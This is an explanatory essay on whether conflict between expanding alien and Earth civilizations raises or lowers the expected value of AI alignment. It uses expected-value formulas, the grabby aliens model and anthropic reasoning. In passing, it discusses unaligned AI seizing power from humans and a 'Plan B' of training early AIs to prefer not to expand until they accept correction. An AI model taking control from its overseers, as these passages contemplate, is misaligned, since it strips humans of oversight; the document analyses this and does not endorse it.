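# How the risk of conflict between cosmic civilizations bears on the expected value of AI alignment

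## What is the claim, and what does a newcomer need to know?

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that pursue what humans would want them to. People who care about the very long-term future have a particular reason to value it, because advanced AI may one day run a civilization that spreads from Earth to other stars. The AI's goals would then determine what happens across a large region of space. In the usual version of the argument, whether alignment succeeds determines whether that region is filled with worthwhile lives or wasted.

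That comparison leaves out other civilizations. If they are spreading too, a civilization from Earth may eventually meet them, whether or not its AI is aligned, and the meeting could lead to war. How it behaves then could matter as much as anything it builds at home. The value of alignment work would therefore depend partly on whether an aligned civilization is more or less likely to fight than an unaligned one, and on how much harm the fighting would do.

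### Expected value and the usual case for alignment

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10. Doubling the chance of winning adds $10. But if half of all winners lose the money on the way home, doubling the chance of winning adds only $5.

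Estimates of the value of alignment work use the same method. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI...*, Maxime Riché (2025) assigns a value of 1 to an aligned future and 0 to an unaligned one. On that scale, raising the probability of alignment from 50% to 51% is worth 0.01, or a hundredth of the value of an aligned future. Such a future could span many galaxies, so even a hundredth of its value is a great deal, and a small chance of success can seem to justify a large effort.

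Riché scores unaligned AI at zero as a middle-ground assumption, since opinions about it vary widely. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe two kinds of failure that earlier writers had in mind. Either an AI kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or some people survive under an AI whose values everyone alive today would consider worthless. In the usual picture, neither future has any value. Sotala and Gloor argue that some futures have negative value. The baseline gap is the difference between the two scores, leaving out conflict between civilizations.

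An aligned civilization, as the term is used here, is a spacefaring civilization from Earth whose AI systems pursue what humans would endorse on reflection. In an unaligned one, the AI systems have goals that humans did not intend and would not endorse. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) adds that an aligned civilization must also be able to act on its values effectively, and that becoming one takes some success in AI governance as well as in engineering. Intent alignment is narrower. An AI has it if it tries to do what its human overseers want, whether or not it succeeds. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel dictator has intent alignment, but it could still build a civilization that most people would reject.

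### Civilizations that expand, and why AI would run them

An expanding civilization settles space quickly and uses what it reaches. Writers also call such civilizations "space-faring" or "grabby". "Grabby" comes from a model by four researchers led by the economist Robin Hanson, which Durham University's *Scientists' model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) explains in plain terms. The fullest extension of that work is Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the future. Cook uses "grabby" only for civilizations that expand at speeds comparable to that of light and visibly change the volume they control. Civilizations that stay on their home planets, however common, have no distant borders to dispute.

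Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that AI systems would run such civilizations, partly because of timing and partly because of competition. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, notes that making another planet habitable is estimated to take at least thousands of years, and expects digital minds, which don't need a habitable planet, to match human intelligence within a few centuries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay mostly from 2014, he argues that even in a gradual transition, humans would eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of machine thinking and would have to hand over control. Cook thinks humanity will likely hand over control of the future to an AI, by design or by accident, and presumes that AI systems would control the other civilizations too.

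The assumption matters because of lock-in, the fixing of values, commitments or decision procedures so that they persist for a very long time. Human institutions drift, but an AI with definite goals has a reason to prevent drift. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that such an AI judges every plan by its current goals, including plans to modify itself or build a successor, so it will tend to choose successors that share those goals. If that is right, a choice engineers make this century could still govern how a civilization behaves at a border it reaches in the far future. Without lock-in, there seems to be little reason to think about such borders now.

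Much of the literature simplifies by treating a whole civilization as one agent with one set of aims. Buhler's *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023) drops the word "civilizations" early on and refers just to AGIs (artificial general intelligences). Tomasik gives a reason to expect a civilization to be unified. A computer, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so central power would be hard to lose through rebellion. The beginner's guide gives a reason to doubt that unity. If settlers leave Earth before humanity has worked out what it wants, the distances between them could make later coordination very hard, and Earth's civilization might become several.

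### Contact, conflict and waste

Contact means that two expanding civilizations meet, either at the border of their territories or by signal. Light travels faster than any ship, so each side could see the other before their borders touch. Cook expects that a civilization expanding from Earth would most likely wait hundreds of millions of years before it even saw another.

Contact between civilizations may lead to trade, conflict, or little at all. Conflict means war, threats that are carried out, or some other destructive struggle that leaves at least one side worse off than an available agreement would. A civilization's conflict-proneness is the probability that it ends up in conflict if it makes contact with another.

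The most important part of that definition is the comparison with an available agreement, as a small example shows. Suppose two civilizations dispute a region of 100 galaxies. Both know that the stronger side would have a 60% chance of winning a war, that the winner would take everything, and that the fighting would ruin 20 of the galaxies. The stronger side can then expect 60% of 80 galaxies, which is 48, and the weaker side can expect 32. If they instead divide the region 60 to 40, both get more than they could expect from fighting.

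Whatever division a war produces, an agreement could have produced it without the damage, and in that sense fighting is a loss even for the winner. The winner of the war holds 80 galaxies, which is more than the 60 it would have received in the division. But the two sides could instead have drawn lots for the whole region at the same odds. The winner of the draw would then hold 100 galaxies, and the loser would be no worse off than if it had lost the war.

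Cook builds a similar loss into a toy model. Every civilization within reach fights for the whole region, and its chance of winning is proportional to its size. The winner gets the volume it would have settled if it had been alone, and the others lose everything. One civilization starting from one planet cannot reach all the space that many civilizations had settled together, so on average each ends up with less than it had settled.

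Capable agents may still go to war. A bargain prevents war only if both sides know the odds, trust each other to keep the bargain, and dislike the damage war would do. An agent with conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite, values harm to others for its own sake and may not see the ruined galaxies as a loss.

A civilization can also lose something that matters to it but not to humans. If an unaligned AI fills its galaxies with something worthless by human standards and then loses half of them in a war, the score stays at 0. The score drops below 0 if the war destroys something valuable on the other side or creates suffering.

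### S-risks and suffering-focused views

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. A large enough civilization could reach that scale even if almost everyone in it were doing well. If it had a trillion times today's human population and one person in a million led a wretched life, there would be a million times as many wretched people as there are people alive today. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish outcomes like this one from those in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones, and from those in which the balance stays negative over all the lives that will ever exist.

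S-risks can come from malice, accident, or conflict. In the preface to its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks conflict among the most important sources, particularly strategic threats against altruistic values made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance.

How much an s-risk weighs against the prospect of good lives depends on one's ethics. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical, so enough happy lives can make up for many miserable ones. Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering, than to creating good lives. On the milder views described in the beginner's guide, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. On stricter views, including negative utilitarianism, no amount of good can compensate for some kinds of suffering. Sotala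 and Gloor list a related intuition, that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people.

Someone who holds a view of this kind may see little wrong with an empty galaxy. The scores of 1 and 0 then lose their meaning, and the chance of a terrible conflict can become the largest term in the expected value, whereas a classical utilitarian might treat it as a correction.

### How the question took shape

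The question grew out of several lines of work. In essays he began in 2011 and revised for years afterwards, Tomasik asked whether colonizing space would increase suffering. He made a short expected-value calculation comparing colonization from Earth with colonization by others, allowing for the possibility that a rogue AI would displace human values. He also noted in passing that more competitors for the same region might be dangerous. In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk began publishing its agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which later writers cite as Clifton (2020). It applied game theory and the study of bargaining to AI systems that might threaten or fight one another, but it dealt mainly with AI on Earth.

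In 2022, Cook added toy versions of trade and conflict to a statistical model of where and when expanding civilizations arise, and argued that the results matter mainly for the design of AI, because of lock-in. A year later, Buhler asked whether an AI from Earth and an alien AI would cooperate or fight when they met. In posts from 2025, Riché added alignment to the calculation by distinguishing the chance that Earth produces a spacefaring civilization from the chance that such a civilization, if it appears, is aligned. Riché also asked what other civilizations would do with the space that Earth leaves free.

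These works do not yet combine conflict and alignment in one model. Cook's toy model of conflict does not distinguish aligned from unaligned civilizations, and Riché's calculation, which does, leaves out war.

### The possible answers

The conflict term is the part of alignment's expected value that comes from its effect on losses through conflict. It can raise or lower the total. If unaligned civilizations would fight more often or more destructively than aligned ones, alignment prevents those extra losses as well as closing the baseline gap, so it is worth more. If aligned civilizations would be just as prone to fight and had more to lose, conflict would destroy some of the gain, and alignment would be worth less. If an aligned civilization's conflicts would do so much additional harm that they outweighed the whole baseline gap, alignment's value would be negative, and work that makes it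 more likely would do harm in expectation. The size of the baseline gap depends on one's moral view, so two people could agree on every fact about war between civilizations and still disagree about which of these cases they are in.

Nobody has yet observed another civilization, and Hanson's team used that absence as one of the inputs to their model. Every probability in this argument is a judgment. Physics and the timing of life on Earth can constrain some of these judgments, but hardly constrain others. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché quotes, pointed out in 2021 that humanity is the only sample anyone has of a species that might colonize space. There is also no sample of how two such civilizations behave when they meet.

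## How does conflict enter the calculation?

If conflict is ignored, moving probability from an unaligned future to an aligned one is worth exactly the baseline gap. The formula below adds a term for conflict. It organizes the existing arguments, and its inputs are illustrative numbers, not estimates.

### Deriving the formula

Assume for now that Earth will certainly produce an expanding civilization, and that only its alignment is uncertain. Let B_A be the value of an aligned future and B_M the value of an unaligned or misaligned one, both without conflict between civilizations. The baseline gap is G = B_A − B_M, which is 1 under the usual scores of 1 for B_A and 0 for B_M.

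To include conflict, let q be the probability of contact, which for now is the same for both kinds of civilization. Let c_A and c_M be the conflict-proneness of an aligned and an unaligned civilization, and let h_A and h_M be the average damage when a conflict occurs, in the same units as G. The damage includes harm to Earth's civilization, the one it fights and any third party. If h is 1, a conflict does as much harm as the loss of an entire aligned future.

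Whoever makes the calculation judges the damage from conflict by their own values. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) use the same standard in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, where they count conflict as harmful "by our lights".

An aligned civilization ends up in conflict with probability q·c_A, so its expected loss is q·c_A·h_A. The same reasoning applies to an unaligned one. The value of each future, with conflict included, is therefore:

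V_A = B_A − q·c_A·h_A

V_M = B_M − q·c_M·h_M

If p is the probability that Earth's civilization is aligned, the expected value of the future is p·V_A + (1 − p)·V_M. Raising p by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the difference between V_A and V_M. Subtracting the second line from the first gives that difference:

V_A − V_M = G + K, where K = q(c_M·h_M − c_A·h_A)

The conflict term, K, compares the expected harm from an unaligned civilization's conflicts with the expected harm from an aligned one's. When G is positive, conflict increases the value of alignment if K is above 0, reduces it if K is between −G and 0, and makes it negative if K is below −G.

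The probability of contact changes the size of K but not its sign, because it multiplies both kinds of loss equally. Someone who thinks aligned civilizations would do less harm through conflict should therefore see any chance of contact as a further reason to work on alignment. For someone who thinks they would do more harm, a higher chance of contact weakens the case for this work and might eventually overturn it.

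### Four worked examples

In all four examples the probability of contact is 0.5, and a conflict does the same damage whichever kind of civilization is involved.

| Example | G | c_A | c_M | h | K | G + K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned civilizations fight more | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.075 | 1.075 |
| Aligned civilizations fight more | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.075 | 0.925 |
| The same, with enormous damage | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
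| The same, with a small baseline gap | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.075 | −0.025 |

In the first example, an unaligned civilization can expect to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 through conflict, and an aligned one 0.5 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.025. Alignment prevents the loss of the other 0.075, so it is worth 7.5% more than it would be in a universe without conflict. The second example swaps the two probabilities, which makes alignment worth 7.5% less. A fourfold difference in how prone civilizations are to conflict therefore changes the value of alignment only slightly.

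The sign reverses for different reasons in the last two examples. With the second example's probabilities and the baseline gap G still at 1, alignment becomes harmful once a conflict does more than about 13 times as much damage as losing an aligned future. If the damage stays at 1, alignment becomes harmful once G falls below 0.075. In the third example, raising the probability of alignment by one percentage point lowers expected value by half a percent of the value of an aligned future, which is 20 times the reduction in the fourth.

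Enormous damage is hard to reach through destruction alone. Suppose that an aligned civilization always fights when it meets another, an unaligned one never does, and every war wipes out both sides. Suppose also that the other side was worth as much as an aligned civilization from Earth, so h_A is 2. With a contact probability of 0.5, K is −1, which reduces the value of alignment only to zero. For damage of 20, a war would have to ruin many civilizations or create suffering that outweighs a great deal of good. Whether an aligned civilization's wars would be this harmful is a separate question from how often it would fight.

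An aligned civilization can be less likely to fight and still lose more from conflict. Suppose it is a quarter as likely to fight as an unaligned one (0.05 against 0.2), but its conflicts do five times as much damage (5 against 1). Its expected loss per contact is then 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the unaligned civilization, and K is slightly negative at −0.025. A lower chance of fighting is therefore not enough on its own to make K positive.

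An unlikely outcome can also account for most of an average. Someone may think that a conflict would most likely do damage of 1, but that there is a one-in-twenty chance it would do damage of 400. The average is then about 21, which is enough to reverse the sign in the second example, although damage of 1 would be far too small to do so. Much of the disagreement about conflict is over these unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

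Conflict-proneness is also an average over all the civilizations that ours might meet. Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that the outcome of a meeting depends heavily on what the other side wants. For example, if alien AIs care more about suffering than Earth's AI does, conflict that generates a lot of suffering is relatively unlikely. Alignment work can change only Earth's side of a meeting.

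### Relaxing the assumptions

The two kinds of civilization may not be equally likely to meet others. An unaligned AI whose goal requires as much matter as possible might settle everything within reach, while an aligned civilization might leave some regions alone. An unaligned AI might equally have no interest in space. With separate contact probabilities q_A and q_M, the conflict term becomes:

K = q_M·c_M·h_M − q_A·c_A·h_A

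In the first example, the aligned civilization is the more peaceful one. If its contact probability is instead 0.9 and the unaligned civilization's is 0.2, the expected losses become 0.045 and 0.04 respectively, and K drops from 0.075 to −0.005. A civilization that seldom fights the neighbours it meets may still fight more often overall if it meets far more of them.

Contact may also bring gains. Two civilizations could exchange knowledge, or each could do something that the other values and that costs it little. Nate Soares, in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), suspects that meeting aliens would be good for humanity in expectation, even though humanity would then control less space. Let t_A and t_M be the value of peaceful contact for the two kinds of civilization. The formula then gains another term:

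q[(1 − c_A)·t_A − (1 − c_M)·t_M]

In the second example, suppose that peaceful contact is worth 0.2 if Earth's civilization is aligned and nothing if it is not. The extra term is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, which raises the value of alignment from 0.925 to 1.005. The gain from one peaceful contact is a fifth of the damage from one conflict, but the aligned civilization has four peaceful contacts for every conflict.

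Peaceful contact might instead be worth the same in both cases, since the gains to the other civilization count too. The benefits of trade then effectively add to h, because a civilization that fights loses them on top of the damage from the war. This favours whichever kind of civilization fights less, but it doesn't show which kind that is.

A larger complication is that alignment work may change whether Earth produces an expanding civilization at all. There are then three possible outcomes, in which an aligned civilization expands from Earth, an unaligned one does, or none does. The value of the third outcome, O, depends on what would happen to the space that Earth leaves free. O is 0 if that space would stay empty, but it could be well above 0 if other civilizations would settle the space and make something worthwhile of it.

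Riché points out in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* that some AI safety work may prevent early AI systems from destroying humanity's prospects along with their own. Such work makes expansion more likely, and some of the civilizations it saves will be unaligned. Suppose it lowers the probability of no expansion by two percentage points, adding half a point to aligned expansion and one and a half to unaligned expansion. We can value aligned expansion at 1 and unaligned expansion at 0, and ignore conflict for simplicity.

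If the space would otherwise stay empty, the work is worth 0.005. If O is 0.5, the half point gains 0.0025 and the other one and a half points lose 0.0075, so the total is −0.005. The work is then harmful even though it makes an aligned civilization more likely, because it also lowers the share of expanding civilizations that are aligned, if that share was above a quarter to begin with.

Riché concludes that, if other civilizations would use most of the space anyway and are about as good at producing value as Earth's, people concerned with the long-term future should aim to raise the probability of alignment given that Earth expands. G + K is the value of that change alone, so it excludes any effect the same work has on the probability of expansion.

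Given the third outcome, it can also help to make an unaligned AI less likely to expand, which Riché calls "Plan B" AI safety. One way might be to train early AI systems to prefer not to colonize space, and to remove the preference later if the systems turn out to accept correction. If O is 0.5 and an unaligned future is worth 0, each unit of probability moved from expansion to non-expansion is worth 0.5. Preventing expansion has some benefit even if the space would stay empty, because an AI that doesn't expand fights no distant wars. With the first example's numbers, the avoided damage is worth 0.1.

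### What could make the baseline gap small

A small gap is one of the two ways the sign can reverse, so the result depends heavily on the usual score of 0 for unaligned AI. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a prevailing approach that counts takeover by misaligned AI among the "roughly zero-value" futures to avoid. If unaligned AI would create a future scoring below 0, G is greater than 1, and conflict would need to do more damage to reverse the sign.

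G could be small either because unaligned futures would be nearly as good as people hope aligned ones will be, or because aligned futures would be worse than hoped. Matthew Barnett (2024) argues for a version of both in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His argument concerns total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the total amount of welfare or satisfied preferences in them. Total utilitarianism gives no special weight to human preferences, so if unaligned AIs have experiences and get what they want, that counts just as much.

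On this view, alignment work matters only if it increases future welfare. Barnett considers two reasons to think it would. One is that unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious. Barnett doubts this, because octopuses are widely thought to be conscious even though their last common ancestor with humans was a simple flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness has evolved more than once, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. Strange goals would not rule out consciousness either, since an AI could take satisfaction in making paperclips much as a person does in owning a luxury watch.

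The other reason is that aligned AIs would be more likely to create happy beings on purpose, because some humans want that. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and many have intuitions that conflict with total utilitarianism, such as wanting to leave natural habitats alone. Barnett expects an aligned AI to spend most of its resources on what existing people want to consume. Any conscious AI workers would then be a by-product of production, as they would be under unaligned AI. Since developers train AI systems largely on human data, even unaligned systems would probably pick up human moral concepts, and some might care more about welfare than humans do. Barnett concludes that, on a total utilitarian view, the value of alignment is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral.

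This kind of uncertainty alone can make G small, even for someone who expects the two futures to differ greatly. If the aligned future has a 60% chance of being better by 0.5 and a 40% chance of being worse by 0.5, the expected gap is only 0.1.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with Barnett about where value will come from. Greenblatt expects nearly all of it to come from agents who deliberately create it, because computation devoted to good experiences could produce far more value than the same computation doing economic work. Such agents could matter even if they were a minority. If 10% of people wanted to use vast amounts of computation for altruistic ends, and the other 90% mostly wanted status goods such as fine land on Earth, the 10% could buy most of the computation cheaply.

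The comparison would then depend on how closely each group's considered idea of the good matches one's own. Greenblatt thinks that thoughtful humans would converge substantially with each other after long reflection, and that AIs would do so less. Even if two agents both want to create good experiences, one might easily get a hundred times less value from the same resources by the other's standards. Greenblatt also asks what AIs would want *given that they had seized power*, rather than what AIs in general would want. AIs willing to take control from humans are not a random sample of systems trained on human data, even if the paperclip maximizer may be a caricature.

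In the same discussion, Greenblatt roughly guesses that leaving the future to other humans would lose a factor of 5 to 20 in value relative to the outcome Greenblatt considers best, and that leaving it to unaligned AI would lose a factor of 20 to 100. If we compare the low ends of the two ranges and then the high ends, an unaligned future would be worth about a fifth to a quarter as much as one under human control. On a scale where the human-controlled future scores 1, G would be between 0.75 and 0.8, which is less than 1 but far too large for reversal in the examples above.

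Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, makes the objection with a toy model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, all consistent with human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. If an aligned AI gives each of humanity's sets equal weight, yours gets a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI instead draws S sets at random from the million. Yours has an S in a million chance of being included and a weight of one in S if it is, so its expected weight is one in a million, whatever S is. By your own standards, the aligned future is a thousand times better, and G is 0.999.

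The result assumes that an AI is no more likely to draw your values than any others. Barnett replies that many intelligent beings may come to care about welfare. If this concern is so fragile that AIs would miss it, Barnett argues, future humans might lose it too, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago. Shah accepts some of this worry but expects to share more with future humans than with AIs. Shah also thinks that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that AIs may have none of these. Animals learn and think with the same brain, and pain might be a solution to that constraint, but current AI training separates learning from thinking. Barnett grants that there are weak reasons to think humans would be more utilitarian than AIs, but sees no strong ones.

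Neither side has much evidence, but they need to establish different things. For G to be as low as 0.05, the two futures would have to be almost equally good in expectation, which requires more than unaligned AIs being conscious or their lives having some value. Barnett's arguments make a gap of 1 hard to defend as a default for total utilitarians, but near-equality is still one possibility among many. Near-equality is harder to justify outside total utilitarianism. Barnett considers alignment clearly valuable for anyone who cares mainly about people alive now or about the survival of the human species, and alignment's benefits to living people do not depend on what happens in other galaxies.

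A smaller gap also changes the expected harm from conflict. An unaligned civilization's own losses add nothing to h_M if it has no value, but they count almost as much as an aligned civilization's when the gap is small. Suppose that any civilization has a one-in-ten chance of a war that destroys half of what it has built and harms no one else. Each future then loses 5% of its expected value, and the gap between them also shrinks by 5%, from 1 to 0.95 or from 0.05 to 0.0475. Conflict of this kind cannot reverse the sign of the gap, however small the gap is. The sign could reverse only if an aligned civilization fought more often than an unaligned one, lost a larger share of what it had when it fought, or did more harm to others.

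## Would an Earth civilization meet others, and would they use what it leaves?

Both answers depend mainly on how common expanding civilizations are. If there are no others, contact is impossible, the conflict term is zero, and any space that Earth leaves free stays empty. If there are many, a civilization that keeps expanding is almost certain to meet one, and most of the space will be used whatever happens on Earth.

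Estimates of whether an Earth civilization would meet others start from the observations that we see no sign of other civilizations and that humans appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, which may be surprisingly early.

### A deadline that would explain why humans are early

The argument that we are early uses a model of evolution that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Dead matter must go through a series of steps to become a civilization, such as the origin of life and the evolution of complex cells. A step is "hard" if it would take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. Few planets complete all the hard steps, and the chance that one does so within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps. Researchers use the same formula for cancer, in which a single cell typically has to acquire six or seven unlikely mutations.

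Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On a planet that completes the steps in time, each step takes about equally long on average, and so does the period left over at the end. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain. That would fit about four hard steps, because four steps and the remaining period divide the total into five roughly equal parts. But life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which would fit about twelve. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses 6 as a cautious middle value and treats 3 to 12 as plausible.

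If a civilization requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. The Sun's total lifetime is about ten billion years, but the smallest stars last for trillions, so most civilizations should appear in the distant future, on planets around small stars. Hanson's team calculates that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

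The team explains our early arrival with a deadline. If expanding civilizations soon fill the universe and stop new ones from developing in their territory, any civilization that develops independently must do so before then. Humans would be early in the history of the stars but would have arrived at a normal time for a civilization like ours.

Apart from n, the model needs only the speed at which civilizations expand and the rate at which expanding civilizations arise. The speed must be high, because slowly growing territories would fill large parts of our sky long before they reached us, and we see none. A civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after it became visible. The team estimates the rate by assuming that our date is typical of the dates on which expanding civilizations start. On these assumptions, such civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the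 universe's volume. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and ours could meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

### Rival rules for reasoning from our own existence

Cook's larger version of the model gives a less definite answer. Of its eight inputs, four describe how hard it is for life to produce a civilization, and two describe which planets are habitable and when. The other two are the share of civilizations that expand and how fast they expand. Cook assigns a range of probabilities to each input, then updates them given that we live when and where we do and see no expanding civilizations.

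People disagree about how to make this update because the evidence includes our own existence as observers. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all *possible* observers, so a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in your position that would exist if it were true. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the *actual* observers in some group, such as the members of all civilizations that have not yet expanded, so a hypothesis gains probability according to the share of that group that would be in your position if it were true.

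Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable. On the first, ours is the only civilization. On the second, there are 1,000 civilizations, and 100 of them see what we see. Self-indication raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 99%, because it implies 100 times as many observers in our position. Self-sampling instead raises the probability that we are alone to about 91%, because only a tenth of observers are in our position on the second hypothesis, compared with all of them on the first.

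Cook's results differ between the two rules in the same way. With self-indication, our future light cone, the region that a signal sent from here could eventually reach, almost certainly contains many expanding civilizations. The probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1% under all three of Cook's sets of starting assumptions. With self-sampling, the probability that our future light cone contains no others is about 85%. That figure depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If one is certain that they can, self-sampling also makes other expanding civilizations likely.

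### Why a total utilitarian might act as if others exist

Cook prefers not to choose between these rules, and instead asks how much your decisions matter in each possible world, giving more weight to worlds where they matter more. In a large enough universe, there may be other people with exactly your memories and evidence, who will decide as you do. Evidential decision theory counts these copies' choices as part of what is at stake, because your choice is evidence of theirs, whereas causal decision theory counts only the effects of your own act.

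For a total utilitarian who accepts the evidential view, the stakes depend on how much space the civilizations of you and your copies will control in total. Suppose that an empty universe and a crowded one are equally probable. In the empty one you have no copies, and your civilization will get 100 units of space. In the crowded one there are 20 of you, and competition leaves each civilization with 30 units, so 600 units are at stake. A total utilitarian should then act as if the crowded universe were six times as probable as the empty one, even while believing that they are equally probable.

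In Cook's model the effect is much stronger than sixfold, and total utilitarians should act as if they were almost certain that others will expand within reach. They should not expect a very large number, though, because in an extremely crowded universe most civilizations would see others in their sky, and few would share our evidence. The model gives around 40 expanding civilizations in a region as large as the one Earth could ever affect. Average utilitarians, who care about the average level of welfare, should usually act as if there were no others, because an Earth civilization matters less to the average when it is one of many.

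In the simulated world of Cook's that best fits the evidence under both rules, a civilization from Earth would control about 0.1% of our future light cone, which would still include at least 100,000 galaxies. Other civilizations would probably become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in twenty million. Cook's simulated world that should matter most to a total utilitarian has far fewer civilizations. Earth's would get about half of the space it could have had alone, and it would typically wait 20 billion years before another became visible.

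Conflict changes this weighting because, in Cook's toy model of war, fighting leaves every civilization with less space on average, so decisions matter less in crowded worlds. If war is probable enough, a total utilitarian should act as if Earth were alone. This applies only to decisions about how Earth's civilization uses the space it ends up with. Decisions that affect whether it fights matter only in crowded worlds, since in an empty universe there is nobody to fight.

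### Disputes over the evidence

Cook and Hanson disagree about whether our early arrival is evidence for a deadline. Cook argues that, since we find ourselves on a short-lived planet, many hard steps and very long-lived habitable planets are unlikely to both be true. Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replies that this restates the puzzle. Without a deadline, one has to assume either few hard steps or short habitable periods, and Cook's starting assumptions already lean towards both. Cook's median for the number of hard steps is 0, 1 or 3, depending on the version. Cook's median for the longest time a planet can stay habitable is about 10 billion years, although by Hanson's account half of all planets last for more than 5 trillion years.

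Cook also tried a wider range of habitable periods, with a median of 500 billion years, and the evidence still lowered the estimate to about 7 billion years. Hanson points out that 60% of the resulting probability falls on cases with fewer than one expanding civilization per observable universe. That is too few to create a deadline, so the calculation mostly shows what follows if there is no deadline.

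Cook replied that much of the puzzle remains even with a deadline. Suppose the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and will be full 20 billion years after it. A planet around a long-lived star could then have up to 15 billion years to produce a civilization, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, its chance of success would be 3⁶, or 729, times as high as Earth's, so we should still expect to find ourselves on such a planet.

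The simplest response is to suppose that planets around small stars are not habitable. The astronomer David Kipping favours this view in a video that Hanson discusses in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. Kipping also objects that nobody knows whether the hard-steps model is true. Hanson and colleagues had already considered whether small stars could host advanced life. Planets around these stars may be hit by violent flares or keep one side permanently facing the star, but these problems rule out advanced life only if it must develop much as it did on Earth. Life on ocean worlds, for example, might escape most of them. Astronomy could eventually settle this part of the dispute, and the answer would matter a great deal under self-sampling but very little under self-indication.

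Lorec's *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* raises a problem that better telescopes would not solve. Hanson expects the civilizations that fill the universe to be populous and sentient. If so, nearly all observers will live in them, long after our time, which makes it more surprising that we live before the universe fills. Hanson's explanation of why we are early works only if we compare ourselves with civilizations that have not yet expanded and leave out the far more numerous observers who come later. His team gives no strong reason for excluding those later observers.

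Other civilizations could also be closer than the models imply if expansion leaves few visible traces, because seeing no sign of them would then be weaker evidence that they are far away. A civilization that hoped to live alongside its neighbours might avoid conspicuous changes to its territory, or allow new civilizations to develop inside it.

The choice between self-indication and self-sampling affects the conflict term more than most of these details do. If we treat the presence of others in our future light cone as roughly equivalent to contact, the probability of contact is close to 1 with self-indication and about 0.15 with self-sampling. Giving each rule equal weight yields about 0.57, close to the 0.5 in the examples above. Using 0.15 instead of 1 reduces the conflict term by a factor of about seven, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much damage a conflict would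 do.

### Would others use the space, and would they use it well?

In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) splits this question into two hypotheses. The "civ-saturation" hypothesis is that other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources that Earth's civilization would have used. The "civ-similarity" hypothesis is that they would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as Earth's civilization. If both are true, little is lost when Earth fails to produce an expanding civilization, which Riché calls existence neutrality.

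Riché's evaluation of saturation, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), takes its best guess from Cook's simulations, with worlds weighted as an evidential total utilitarian would weight them. A more conservative figure of 64% comes from Lukas Finnveden's 2019 calculations. He estimated that a civilization from Earth would get about 5% of the universe it could reach, and that if it did not exist, other civilizations would use 64% of that share and leave 36% unused.

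The true figure could be higher, because if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and expand into space. Earth has perhaps one or two billion years of habitability left. The resources would then go to this later civilization, even in a universe with no aliens. But stars burn out and some resources decay, so a region that Earth's civilization could have settled early may be worth less if others reach it later.

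Riché's argument for similarity starts from the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that Earth's civilization is typical unless evidence suggests otherwise. We know very little about how a civilization's origins affect what it does with its galaxies billions of years later, so learning that it began with humans instead of aliens should hardly change our estimate of what it will do. Riché adds that civilizations that reach space may have faced similar evolutionary and economic competition, which would make them more alike than a random sample of possible minds.

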